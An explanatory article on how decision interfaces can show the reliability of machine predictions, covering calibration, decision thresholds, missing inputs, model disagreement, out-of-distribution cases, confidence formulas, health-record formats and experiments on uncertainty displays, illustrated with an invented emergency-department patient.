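# Showing decision-makers how far to trust a machine prediction: uncertainty, missing evidence, model disagreement and unfamiliar cases

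## Predictions, uncertainty and the person who decides

A decision interface is the screen, report or alert through which a person receives a machine prediction and acts on it. In a hospital, it may be a panel in the patient's record that shows the estimated probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor reads it and decides whether to start antibiotics. A loan officer sees an applicant's estimated chance of default and approves the loan, refuses it or asks for more documents. A child welfare worker who answers a call about possible neglect may see a risk score computed from the family's past contacts with public services, and must decide whether to send an investigator.

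In each of these settings, software supplies a number and a person makes the decision, and is usually accountable for it. The number deserves more weight in some cases than in others, but the number alone does not show which. Two applicants may have the same estimated chance of default although one has ten years of credit history on file and the other has three months. Researchers who work on decision interfaces study what else to show people so that they can tell such cases apart, and whether the extra information improves their decisions.

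### Calibration and two sorts of uncertainty

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes calibration as a common minimum goal for the models behind such screens. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% probability turn out positive. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so nobody can check it on a single borrower, who either defaults or does not.

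Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that a model that gave every patient the average risk of all patients would be perfectly calibrated but useless. They also separate two sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty (aleatoric, in the technical literature) remains however much the model learns, given the inputs it has. It comes from noisy measurements and from different outcomes among patients with similar records. Model uncertainty (epistemic) comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more or better training data could reduce it. In their example of a breast-cancer model, the training data may include few young women because the disease is more common in older women, and the model may then make more errors on young women. Records of more young women would help with that, but reducing the uncertainty from an unreliable clinical test would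 require a better test.

### The decision threshold

What to do about a given probability depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that missing a patient who is about to deteriorate costs 4 units of harm and a needless intervention costs 1, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Let p be the probability of deterioration. Doing nothing then costs 4p on average. Intervening costs 1 − p, because the intervention is needless only if the patient was going to be fine. Intervening is the cheaper course when

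1 − p < 4p, that is, when p > 1/(1 + 4) = 20%.

This is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting does less harm, on average, than not acting. It equals the harm of a needless intervention divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of a missed case. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* reaches the same 20% for a cancer when missing it would do four times the harm of an unnecessary invasive procedure. At the threshold, a decision-maker would be indifferent between intervening and not, and *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* describes it as an implicit statement of the ratio between the two harms. A hospital that sets an alert at 20% is therefore treating a miss as four times as harmful as a needless intervention, whether or not anyone there discussed it.

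The 20% threshold need not suit everyone. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. The 20% also depends on the assumption that the intervention works. If it averted only half the harm, leaving a harm of 2 for a treated patient who was going to deteriorate, the threshold would rise to one third.

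In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a fast pulse. A model uses her vital signs, blood results and history to estimate the chance that she will deteriorate within a day, and the doctor's screen shows "15% risk of deterioration". With the costs above, the expected cost is 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 for ordinary observation and 0.85 for intervening, which here means a monitored bed and a call to the intensive-care team. The 15% risk is below the threshold for intervening, so the doctor keeps her under ordinary observation.

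### Four ways to arrive at 15%

Whether that was the right decision depends on where the 15% came from. The estimate may be well supported, with every input present and a model that learned from thousands of similar patients, about 15 in 100 of whom deteriorated. In that case, the remaining uncertainty is mostly data uncertainty. Repeating the tests would not reduce it, and ordinary observation is a sound choice.

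Or the laboratory has not yet returned her lactate, a blood measure that rises when tissues are short of oxygen, and the software has filled in a typical value (a step called imputation) so that the model can run. The 15% then assumes that her lactate is typical, which nobody yet knows. It makes sense to get the result before deciding, since a high value could raise the estimate above the threshold.

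The hospital may instead run five models, each acceptable on its own, and display their average. Suppose they predict 4%, 5%, 6%, 25% and 35%. The average is 15%, which is far from all five predictions, and two of them are high enough to justify intervention. The doctor then has reason to look for the finding that makes the models disagree, and to ask a senior colleague who has not seen the screen to examine the patient.

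Finally, she may have had a heart transplant, but the training data contained no transplant patients. A case that differs from the data a model was trained on is called out-of-distribution (OOD). The model still produces a number, but that number is not based on similar patients. The operation cuts the nerves that slow the heart, so a transplanted heart beats faster at rest, and even her pulse does not mean what it usually would. The doctor should disregard the 15%, rely on the examination and call the transplant team.

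In *CURE-AI*, a proposed framework for clinical software, Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026) similarly argue that a 20% uncertainty bound reported by a hypothetical system means nothing until someone knows its source. If one easily collected laboratory value is missing, the system should ask for it. If the record is complete and the spread reflects biological variability, the system should advise against further tests, and it should leave the decision to a human if the intervention is dangerous enough. The framework is a design illustrated with one invented scenario, and it has not been tested with clinicians.

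The technical terms are not always used consistently. Zikos and colleagues count missing inputs as epistemic uncertainty, but by the definitions above, a missing lactate fits data uncertainty better, since a million more training patients would not reveal this woman's result. The doctor orders the test either way. But a screen that showed only "high epistemic uncertainty" could lead one reader to call the laboratory and another to contact the model's developers. Showing "lactate missing" would avoid that confusion.

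The aim of showing such things is appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong. Bhatt and colleagues expect people who treat all outputs alike, whatever their uncertainty, to overrely on some predictions and neglect other, accurate ones. But a prediction given as a probability is harder to call wrong. If the patient with the well-supported 15% deteriorates, neither the model nor the doctor has necessarily made a mistake, because 15 in 100 such patients do. Hullman and colleagues object to judging a diagnosis by hindsight for the same reason, since a doctor can reason correctly to the most likely disease when the patient has a rarer one. An interface can only be expected to prevent errors in which the available evidence, properly used, would have put the patient on the other side of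 the threshold.

Only the doctor may have some of that evidence. Perhaps he noticed that the woman could not finish a sentence without stopping for breath, and the model has no input for that. Hullman and colleagues show that a calibrated probability is then not enough to decide by. Acting above the threshold and waiting below it gives the lowest expected loss if the probability reflects everything the decision-maker knows. A model's probability reflects only the model's inputs, and when the doctor's private evidence is stronger than those inputs, following the probability can lead to a greater loss than ignoring it. To combine his evidence with the model's, the doctor has to know what went into the 15%.

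### The argument for disclosure

Imagine 100 patients whose screens all show a 15% risk, of whom 15 will deteriorate. A doctor who sees only that figure keeps all of them under ordinary observation, with a loss of 4 for each deterioration, or 60 in total. Now add to the screen any mark that separates 80 patients with a true risk of 10% from 20 with a true risk of 35%. The two groups will have 8 and 7 deteriorations, so the original 15% was perfectly calibrated but hid the difference between them. The doctor leaves the 80 under observation, for a loss of 8 × 4 = 32, and intervenes for the 20. Thirteen of those interventions are needless, with a loss of 1 each, so the total falls from 60 to 45. If the mark had instead separated risks of 14% and 19%, both below the threshold for intervening, the doctor would have kept all 100 under observation and the total would have stayed at 60.

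The total cannot rise for someone who uses the mark correctly. This follows from a general result in Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which calls one source of information more informative than another if it allows every expected loss that the other allows, whatever the decision and its losses. Blackwell proved that one signal is more informative than another whenever the second could be produced from the first without knowing anything more about the truth. A screen with the mark meets this condition because covering the mark produces the screen without it. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states the theorem in terms of garbling, the addition of noise to a signal, which cannot raise expected utility.

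Because the guarantee holds whatever the losses, an interface designer doesn't need to know each doctor's threshold to know that every ideal doctor will decide at least as well, on average, with the fuller screen. For a particular patient, true information can still change the decision for the worse.

A similar result in philosophy concerns evidence that is free to collect. According to Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, L. J. Savage and I. J. Good each showed that the expected utility of free information is never negative for a person who revises beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Graves extends the proof to evidence that is itself uncertain, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under the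 plausible existing decision theories, the theorem does not extend to people whose beliefs are imprecise. This limit matters for the patient with five models, because a doctor who concludes only that the risk is "somewhere between 4% and 35%" has an imprecise belief.

### Limited attention and misread signals

The usual, more practical objection is that Blackwell's argument concerns a reader who takes in information without effort and draws the right conclusion from it. A doctor at the end of a night shift may find the information hard to take in and may draw the wrong conclusion.

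Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) model the first difficulty in *Attention Management*. A well-meaning adviser provides information to a person who must spend effort to take it in. The adviser cares about the quality of the decision but not about the effort. Full disclosure is always the best policy when there is only one issue to learn about, but with several, the adviser can do better by withholding some information so that the person attends to the rest. Full disclosure is also not the best policy in *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), a related model by the same economists. These are theorems about idealised agents, but a screen that reports a risk, a missing test, disagreement among models and an unfamiliar history plausibly raises several issues at once.

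Misreading can do harm even when attention is plentiful. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a family of loss functions that includes squared error, the gain from AI assistance equals the value of its information to a perfect user minus a penalty for misuse. The same calculation works for the 100 patients. The marks were worth 15 units to an ideal doctor. If they made a real doctor so wary of the screen that he intervened for everybody, the loss would be 85 units, 40 more than the ideal doctor's and 25 more than with no marks.

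Amin and colleagues focus on one form of misuse, counting shared evidence twice. In their example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two flags from independent evidence raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI only repeated what the doctor had already found in the same X-ray, its flag would add nothing, and a doctor who took it for independent confirmation would put the probability at 83% when it was still 6.5%. In their model, when a moderate amount of the evidence is shared, a weak AI leaves a person who double-counts worse off than no AI, and withholding it is the best policy. They assume this bias, although they point to an earlier experiment in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses under some conditions. The bias is also not a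 straightforward argument against disclosure, since a doctor would need a list of the AI's inputs to avoid counting them twice.

An experiment gives another reason not to trust theory alone. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Between the first and final rounds, they practised with the output of a neural network that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which matched the network's accuracy and so were often near-certain. The third saw only categories, without probabilities. In the final round, without the network, only the group that had practised with the overcautious probabilities was better calibrated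 than before. Its calibration error fell from about 0.06 to about 0.04, where 0 is perfect, while the other groups' error hardly changed. Accuracy rose slightly in all three groups, with no evident difference between them.

The experiment measured what novices had learned, not how well experts decide while using a display, so it is not evidence that an emergency department should show cautious figures. But a designer who had chosen among the three displays by checking the network's calibration would have rejected the only one that improved its readers' calibration. A hospital that adds "lactate missing" next to the 15% would likewise need a trial to find out whether its doctors order the test or learn to ignore the note.

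## How information about reliability is lost before it reaches the screen

The doctor in the earlier example needed to know that a laboratory value was missing, that five models disagreed or that the patient had a transplanted heart. The hospital's software usually holds such information at some point. The laboratory system lists the lactate as pending, and a program that averages five predictions receives each one separately. But the data passes through several programs before the doctor reads "15% risk of deterioration", and each program passes on less than it received.

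### What each step discards

Suppose all three problems affect the same woman. If the model accepts only a limited length of input, part of her history may never reach it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) audits Laya and Jev, two models that choose among written options. The multilingual version of Laya accepts 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software cuts off the rest without warning. The model could therefore miss a transplant mentioned only in an old letter at the end of a long file.

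Next, the software replaces the missing lactate with a typical value. Later programs cannot distinguish this value from a measurement unless it is flagged. Another program then averages the five predictions of 4%, 5%, 6%, 25% and 35%. Five models that all predicted about 15% would have produced the same average. Both steps can be reasonable, since the model needs a lactate value to run and the average may be the best single estimate, but information is lost when the software passes on only the result.

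Another program may then turn the probability into an answer. If it picks the more likely outcome, it reports "will not deteriorate" for every patient with a risk below 50%. That threshold is right only if a missed deterioration and a needless intervention do equal harm. Under the relative harms used earlier, a patient with a 35% risk should have a monitored bed, but this program would report her as stable.

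An alert set at 20% fits those costs better, but it doesn't distinguish a patient at 1% from one at 19%, so a doctor who would rather intervene at 10% can't tell which patients without an alert are above that level. The alert also doesn't show how well the threshold has performed. Brom tested thresholds meant to guarantee a chosen accuracy among the answers that software accepts without human review. Thresholds picked because they reached the target on a sample of labelled cases failed to keep the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that adds a statistical safety margin kept it in all 190. When Brom set a 95% guarantee for Jev on English text, the guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

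Rounding and colouring are usually the last steps to remove information. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which used Jev to extract facts from police reports of road crashes, found that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01, although the supplier's documentation states no precision. With ordinary rounding, 0.00 can stand for anything up to 0.5%. If missing a disease did 400 times the harm of a needless test, the threshold for testing would be 1/401, or about 0.25%, and the unrounded probability behind a 0.00 could be on either side of it. Colours discard more information than this. If green covers everything below 20%, a patient at 19% looks the same as one at 1% and different from one at 21%.

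None of these steps uses new information about the patient, so by Blackwell's result an ideal reader cannot gain from them. Real readers have limited attention, which justifies showing less on the screen but doesn't justify deleting the underlying data.

### How three probabilities become one "confidence"

Some recent decision software summarises its probabilities in a single confidence number. In September 2026 TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first of what it calls System One models. A program sends Jev a description of a case, a question and a list of possible answers. In a single pass, Jev returns a probability for each answer and a field named "confidence". It writes no text. Other companies released similar models within weeks, and developers use them to route messages and sort cases by urgency.

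Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested five openly available models of this type and worked out how they calculate that field. In four of them it depends on entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the options. For K options with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the entropy is

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K),

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is 0 when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all options are equally likely. The four models return

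confidence = 1 − H(p)/ln K,

which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for complete concentration on one option. Delaunay compared the formula with 600 returned values and found no difference larger than the rounding error of computer arithmetic.

The audit's example is a 58-year-old man with chest pressure and very low blood pressure. The smallest model assigns probabilities of 0.896 to "immediate", 0.061 to "urgent" and 0.043 to "non-urgent". The corresponding entropy terms are 0.098, 0.171 and 0.135, so the two unlikely options contribute about three quarters of the 0.404 total. Dividing that total by ln 3, or 1.099, gives 0.368, and the confidence is 1 − 0.368 = 0.632.

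The fifth model, Clef-27B, instead rescales the highest probability so that an even split gives 0:

confidence = (highest probability − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K).

For the same patient this would be 0.844. According to Brom, Jev uses this second formula, while Laya returns the highest probability under one name and the entropy version under another. The same three probabilities can therefore appear as a confidence of 0.896, 0.844 or 0.632, depending on the supplier and the field. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) explains that, on ordered scales, Jev's confidence falls less when the remaining probability is on a neighbouring level than when it is on a distant one.

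For the woman with a 15% risk of deterioration, the three formulas give 0.85, 0.70 and 0.39. They would give the same values if her risk were 85%, because none of them depends on which outcome is more likely.

Brom proves that with three or more options, the entropy formula and the highest probability can rank cases differently. Take one patient with probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and another with 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. By the highest probability, the model is more confident about the second patient. The entropy formula reverses the order, giving 0.37 for the first and 0.14 for the second. A department that sent the least confident case to a senior doctor would send the first patient if it used the highest probability and the second if it used the entropy formula.

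The software calculates both 0.896 and 0.632 before anyone knows the outcome, so neither is a measured accuracy. A hospital can test the 0.896 by checking whether about 90% of the answers given this probability turn out right, but the 0.632 only describes how concentrated the three probabilities are. The same model was right on 63.7% of the audit's triage cases, but the similarity to 0.632 is a coincidence because the formula does not use that figure.

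### Comparing the probabilities with outcomes

Delaunay checked the probabilities on three sets of 300 cases (150 for Clef-27B). For the triage set, a program assembled invented patient descriptions from templates. The task in the e-SNLI set is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. HANS is a similar test whose sentence pairs mislead models that rely on matching words. To measure calibration error, Delaunay sorted the predictions into ten bands by their highest probability, took the gap in each band between the average probability and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its band. The last two columns of the table cover requests with two questions, discussed below.

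| Model (billions of parameters) | Triage: correct | Triage: calibration error | HANS: correct | HANS: calibration error | Category changed | Yes/no answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1 (0.8) | 63.7% | 0.151 | 66.3% | 0.213 | 2.7% | 11.7% |
| Tev1 (4) | 98.0% | 0.108 | 93.3% | 0.030 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Nimble (9) | 99.7% | 0.090 | 89.3% | 0.087 | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| Clef-Flash (9) | 97.3% | 0.098 | 92.3% | 0.075 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
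| Clef (27) | 100% | 0.091 | 94.0% | 0.032 | 0.4% | 16.9% |

The smallest model was overconfident on the triage cases. It gave its chosen category an average probability of 78% but was right 64% of the time, and most of its errors were urgent patients it classed as immediate. On e-SNLI, its calibration error was only 0.037, so a supplier that tested it on those sentences alone could have called it well calibrated. The larger models were too cautious on the triage cases. Clef-27B made no mistakes, so its calibration error of 0.091 means it gave its answers an average probability of about 91% when 100% would have been accurate. The other three made so few mistakes that most of their calibration error must also come from excess caution.

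On HANS, the larger decision models were better calibrated than Google's Gemma4-8B, a general language model. But on the triage cases, Gemma had the lowest calibration error of all, 0.003, when Delaunay took Gemma's probabilities from the first token of its answer.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by one adjustable amount. It reduced the triage error to 0.015 or less for the four larger models, but only to 0.091 for the smallest. To fit the correction, Delaunay needed cases with known answers from the same set, and a hospital would likewise need outcomes from its own patients. The audit's results would not substitute for those outcomes, because its descriptions came from templates and a third of them were immediate emergencies, a far higher share than in ordinary practice.

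The confidence field was also slightly worse than the top probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong HANS answer from the smallest model, the right answer had the higher top probability 68% of the time and the higher confidence 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the triage cases the two measures were almost equal. Part of the HANS gap probably arose because the confidence field counted uncertainty that made no difference to the answer. HANS has only two answers, so Delaunay added together two of the model's three options, but uncertainty between those two still lowered the confidence field.

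### Several questions in one request

Developers can save time by sending several questions about a case in one request. Delaunay asked each model for a category and a yes/no answer (for triage, whether the patient needs immediate care), first in separate requests and then in the same one. The last two columns of the table show how often the answer changed. The smallest model's accuracy on the yes/no triage question fell from 63.3% to 58.0% when the questions were combined.

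These models process a request from beginning to end, so whatever comes first can affect the answer to a later question. In a follow-up test on 450 cases, putting the yes/no question first reduced the share of the smallest model's yes/no answers that changed from 22.4% to 0.9%. An irrelevant companion question, whether the text was in English, also changed only 0.9% of them. The exact size of the effect is doubtful, because Delaunay describes the 450 cases as a subset of the 900, and 22.4% of the subset is compatible with 11.7% of the whole only if almost none of the other 450 answers changed. The 4-billion-parameter Tev1 was almost unaffected but the largest model was not, so the effect does not simply shrink as models grow. The order of the answer options also mattered for the smallest model, which changed 11.1% of its category answers when Delaunay shuffled the options.

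Delaunay recommends asking safety-critical questions alone, or at least first. Anyone trying to reproduce or investigate the output "immediate, 0.896" would also need the complete request, in its original order.

### Passing on evidence with its reliability

*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes a format for passing evidence between programs. One program reads each source separately and passes on four items: a hypothesis, a reliability category, a rationale and the provenance (where the evidence came from). A second program combines the results using a fixed rule, which can also return no conclusion. For the letter in the woman's file, the hypothesis might be "previous heart transplant", with a high reliability category, the relevant sentence as the rationale, and the letter's author and date as the provenance.

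The reliability category is the main difference from a confidence field. Wu bases the categories on things anyone can check, such as whether the source was long enough to be informative and whether the reading program gave a reason grounded in the text. Developers can then use past outcomes to estimate the error rate for each category. Wu does not use a language model's self-reported confidence, because earlier research found it poorly calibrated.

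Wu also describes how a program loses information when it adds up votes. Suppose that a reader reports a condition in 90% of the sources when it is present and in 20% when it is absent, and that the condition has a prior probability of 20%. If the reader reports it in two of three sources, its probability is about 39%. If the reader reports it in two of six, the probability is about 0.1%, because the reader would probably have reported it in the other four if it were present. A program that counts only the positive reports treats both cases alike. The argument fails if the other sources never dealt with the question, because their silence would then not be informative.

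The format has limits that matter for the emergency patient. Reading each source separately misses inferences that need two sources together, as Wu acknowledges, and only someone who knows about the patient's transplant can interpret her fast pulse correctly. Each set of four items also describes a source that the program has read, so nothing shows that a laboratory result has not arrived. The running system whose performance Wu measured still adds up hand-set weights, and the better rule for combining evidence has been derived but not implemented.

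### A decision record for one prediction

A decision record, the structured data that accompanies one prediction, has to include what information was missing as well as what the software read. The table shows an example record for the woman in the emergency department, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | Screen or storage |
|---|---|---|
| Question and output | Deterioration within 24 hours: 0.150 | Show, rounded |
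| Time | Calculated at 02:10; repeat when the lactate arrives | Show |
| Inputs used | Every value with its source and time, such as pulse 118 at 02:04 | Store; show any that are out of date |
| Inputs missing | Lactate: sample sent at 01:50, result pending; model used 1.5 mmol/L; a result of 4 would raise the risk to 24% | Show |
| Model outputs | 4%, 5%, 6%, 25%, 35%; combined by averaging | Store; show that two of five exceed the threshold |
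| OOD status | Outside the training data: heart transplant | Show first |
| Measured reliability | Of 1,200 earlier patients given 10–20%, 14% deteriorated; none had a transplant | Store; show on request |
| Decision threshold | 20%, from harms of 4 for a miss and 1 for a needless intervention | Show |
| Request | Complete input, questions and options in order; nothing cut off | Store; show if anything was cut off |
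| Versions | Models, rule for filling in values, threshold, screen design | Store |
| Display and response | What the doctor saw and did, and when | Store |

A field belongs on the screen if its value for this patient could change what the doctor does next. The transplant comes first because it makes the 15% unusable. The pending lactate comes next because the result could move the estimate across the threshold. The model version doesn't help at the bedside, but an investigator will need it if the hospital later finds that one version underestimated risk. This division rests on a design argument, and only a trial could show whether it helps doctors make better decisions.

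Under the same rule, the screen shows only the risk, its time and the threshold for a patient with complete inputs, models that agree and many similar patients in the training data. This gives the doctor less to read, but the lack of a warning could mean either that the software compared the patient with the training data and found nothing unusual, or that it never ran the comparison. The OOD field therefore needs three values (inside, outside and not checked), and the screen has to show both "outside" and "not checked".

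The record keeps the data from before each step that discards information. Anyone with the five outputs can average them, apply another threshold or choose another colour scheme, but nobody can recover the outputs from a green light.

### What existing formats can carry

Hospitals already exchange much of this information in standard formats. One widely used format for health records is FHIR, published by the standards body HL7. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019) lists 15 codes for why an expected value is absent. The pending lactate would get "temp-unknown", for a value that may still become known. If nobody had done the test, the code would be "not-performed", and if the analyser had failed, it would be "error". A transplant history hidden for privacy reasons would be "masked". The doctor would wait for the pending result, order the test that wasn't done, repeat the one that failed, and ask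 the patient about the hidden history. HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* defines how to attach the reason to the missing element itself. None of the codes covers a value that software has replaced with an estimate, so a record needs a separate field for that.

FHIR also has a RiskAssessment format, with fields for the outcome, its probability, the time frame, a rationale and the source data considered (the "basis" field). The probability can be a number or a range, so one prediction entry can hold 15% or 4–35%, but not both. HL7's *RiskAssessment definitions* describe the range only as the "lower and upper bounds of certainty", so 4–35% could be a statistical interval or the spread among five models.

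A newer guide, HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, covers the use of AI directly and defines an AI algorithm broadly enough to include a deterioration score. In the working build of version 1.0.0, every item of health data that AI has influenced must carry a label, but the label does not show how AI was used. An optional provenance entry can add the model and its version, the inputs, the time and any human review. A hospital can therefore comply with the label alone, which would not help the doctor with any of the woman's three problems. The guide suggests recording inputs so that people can see which data the model had and which it lacked. An earlier ballot version also listed the completeness and accuracy of the input data as things to record, but the requirements page of the later build omits them. That page also defines no field for uncertainty, model disagreement or OOD status.

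Radiology has gone further in one respect, because its format comes with requirements for the display. IHE, an organisation that specifies how medical systems should work together, publishes a profile called *AI Results*. It defines types of result, how to encode each one in the standard format for medical images, and the minimum that a radiologist's workstation must be able to show. The types that IHE Europe lists include findings, measurements, and locations and regions in the image. According to IHE Europe's *AIR_Test_Data*, a human monitor at IHE's testing events checks the display on each supplier's workstation against the requirements. A hospital could test in the same way whether "lactate pending" reaches the screen. A companion profile, which IHE released for trial use in June 2025, covers the later step of recording how people assessed the AI's findings. IHE Europe (2025) says this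 profile is for clinical workflow and monitoring, so it corresponds to part of the last row in the table above.

*AIR Datasets and Root Results*, IHE's proposal to extend the radiology profile, would add a confidence and a "potential significance" to results so that workstations can filter and sort them. Unless the profile also specifies how to calculate the confidence, two suppliers could calculate confidences of 0.896 and 0.632 from the same three probabilities, and the workstation would rank one finding above the other.

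## Displaying probabilities, ranges and sets of possible answers

The decision record for the woman in the emergency department stores her risk as 0.150. A designer can show this as a percentage, a count of patients, a word, a range or a picture. For questions with several possible answers, such as which infection she has, the software can also list the answers that remain plausible. People can misread each format in different ways, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether any of them improves decisions.

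### One risk in five formats

The table shows her risk in each format. For the interval and the dot plot, we assume that the software has also estimated how far off the 15% could be.

| Format | On the screen | What the reader learns | How a reader can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 15% | A value to compare with the 20% threshold | Taking it for the severity of her illness or for the model's error rate |
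| Frequency | 15 of 100 patients like this | The value and the group it refers to | Believing that the hospital followed 100 closely matching patients |
| Verbal label | Low risk | The band that contains the value | Taking "low" to mean "below the threshold for acting" |
| Interval | 10–22% | How far off the estimate could be | Treating every value in the range as equally likely, or 22% as the worst case |
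| Dot plot | 20 dots between 8% and 25%, most of them near 15% | Which parts of the range are more likely | Taking each dot for a patient |

Researchers have recommended frequencies over percentages since the 2000s because many people misinterpret probabilities. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, judge the evidence for this advice inconclusive. But a frequency refers to a group, which can help a doctor notice that a patient does not belong to it. For example, "15 of 100 patients like this" is plainly wrong for a transplant patient if the training data contained none. The denominator also matters. Risks of 16% and 24% both round to "2 of 10", although they are on different sides of the 20% threshold.

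Different readers attach different numbers to the same word, as Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, acknowledge about the labels in their own experiments on house prices. Their four labels, from "very low" to "very high", each covered a quarter of the range of cases, so "very high" meant high compared with other cases and not necessarily high in itself. If a hospital labelled risks in this way and the top quarter of its patients began at 8%, a patient at 9% would have a "very high" risk and still be far below the threshold for intervening. (Words such as "probably" that a language model chooses for itself raise further problems.)

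The effect of colours depends in the same way on where one band ends and the next begins. Markus and colleagues asked 104 people to play customer service agents and match ten emails with the right one of eight prepared replies, which a simulated AI had ranked. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply and the other saw a traffic light. The AI ranked the right reply second for two of the emails. For one email, the top two replies had scores of 0.50 and 0.24, shown as a yellow and a red light in the traffic-light group. Among people who saw scores, 51 of 53 answered correctly, compared with 43 of 51 who saw lights. For another email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43 and both lights were yellow. This time, 45 of 51 people who saw lights answered correctly, compared with 35 of 53 who saw scores.

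Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light steered people away from the right reply, while two yellow lights made them choose for themselves. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and they have no explanation for why the group with lights also did worse on a third email. They are also inconsistent about which emails contained the AI's errors. Results from a few emails cannot show whether colours or numbers are better in general, but they suggest that moving the boundary between yellow and red could have reversed the result for a particular case.

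### When a range can change the decision

A range does not always give the reader a reason to act differently, even though it looks more informative than a single number. Suppose the 15% is the average of two equally likely possibilities, a risk of 5% and a risk of 25%. If the doctor has to decide now, he can ignore the range. With the harms used earlier, the expected harm of ordinary observation is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 if the risk is 5% and 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 if it is 25%. The average is 0.60, exactly as with a firm 15%. The expected harm of intervening is still 0.85, so observation remains the better choice.

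The range becomes useful if a blood test would reveal which possibility is true. The doctor could then observe the patient if the probability is 5%, with a harm of 0.20 units, and intervene if it is 25%, with a harm of 0.75. The average harm falls from 0.60 to 0.475, so the test is worth doing if it causes less than 0.125 units of harm, including any harm from the delay.

A range helps a reader who can look for more evidence, or who already knows something about which end of the range applies. In most experiments on displays, people are shown a case and asked for an answer, with no chance to look for more evidence and no such knowledge to draw on.

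### Experiments with displayed uncertainty

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) report two large online experiments. Participants read descriptions of loan applicants, students or people from a census, and chose between two possible answers, such as whether a student would pass or fail. Each participant judged 40 cases and learned after each one whether their answer was right.

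The first experiment had 445 participants in three groups. One had no help, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a picture of how uncertain it was. The prediction alone raised accuracy considerably. Adding the uncertainty raised it a little further, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, where the usual limit is 0.05). People who saw the uncertainty were also better at judging which of their answers were right, and they did not take significantly longer.

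In the second experiment, Marusich and colleagues showed all 600 participants some form of uncertainty, so only the first experiment provides evidence that showing it helps. They varied whether the uncertainty was a single value or a distribution, and whether it appeared as a needle on a scale or a dot plot. Neither choice made a significant difference to accuracy. Single values and distributions would be expected to work equally well in this task, because participants had to pick one of two answers immediately, and an ideal reader needed to know only which answer was more likely.

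*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), an earlier study, found that showing people a model's confidence changed when they relied on it but did not make their final answers more accurate. In the experiment, 72 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts such as age, education and occupation, then chose whether to use the model's prediction instead. Half of them also saw a confidence statement, for example that the prediction was correct 8 times out of 10 for similar individuals. When the model's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the statement switched to the model's answer more often than people who did not. Those who did not see it relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence.

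### Explaining the conflicting results

Marusich and colleagues suspect that poorly calibrated numbers explain some of the mixed results in earlier research. Poor calibration can make a display harmful, but it does not explain the difference between these two experiments. In the income experiment, the researchers checked their model's probabilities and found that they matched the outcomes very well.

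The check by Marusich and colleagues gives little evidence that the model's probabilities were accurate. For each case, they made 100 copies with small random changes, ran the model on each copy and took the range that contained 95% of the results. They then measured the squared difference between each probability and the true outcome, coded as 0 or 1, and found that an average of about 0.25 separated right predictions from wrong ones. But a yes/no prediction is wrong exactly when the model gives the true answer a probability below 50%, which makes the squared difference greater than 0.25. The separation therefore follows almost entirely from arithmetic. It does not show that predictions given a probability of 80% were right 80% of the time. The displayed range shows how sensitive the model is to small changes in its inputs, not where the person's true risk is likely to lie.

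Sample size is a simpler explanation. The gain in the first experiment by Marusich and colleagues was about 0.27 standard deviations, calculated from their test statistic. The income experiment compared two groups of 36 people, and an experiment of that size would detect such a gain only about one time in five. The two results are therefore compatible with a small benefit in both experiments.

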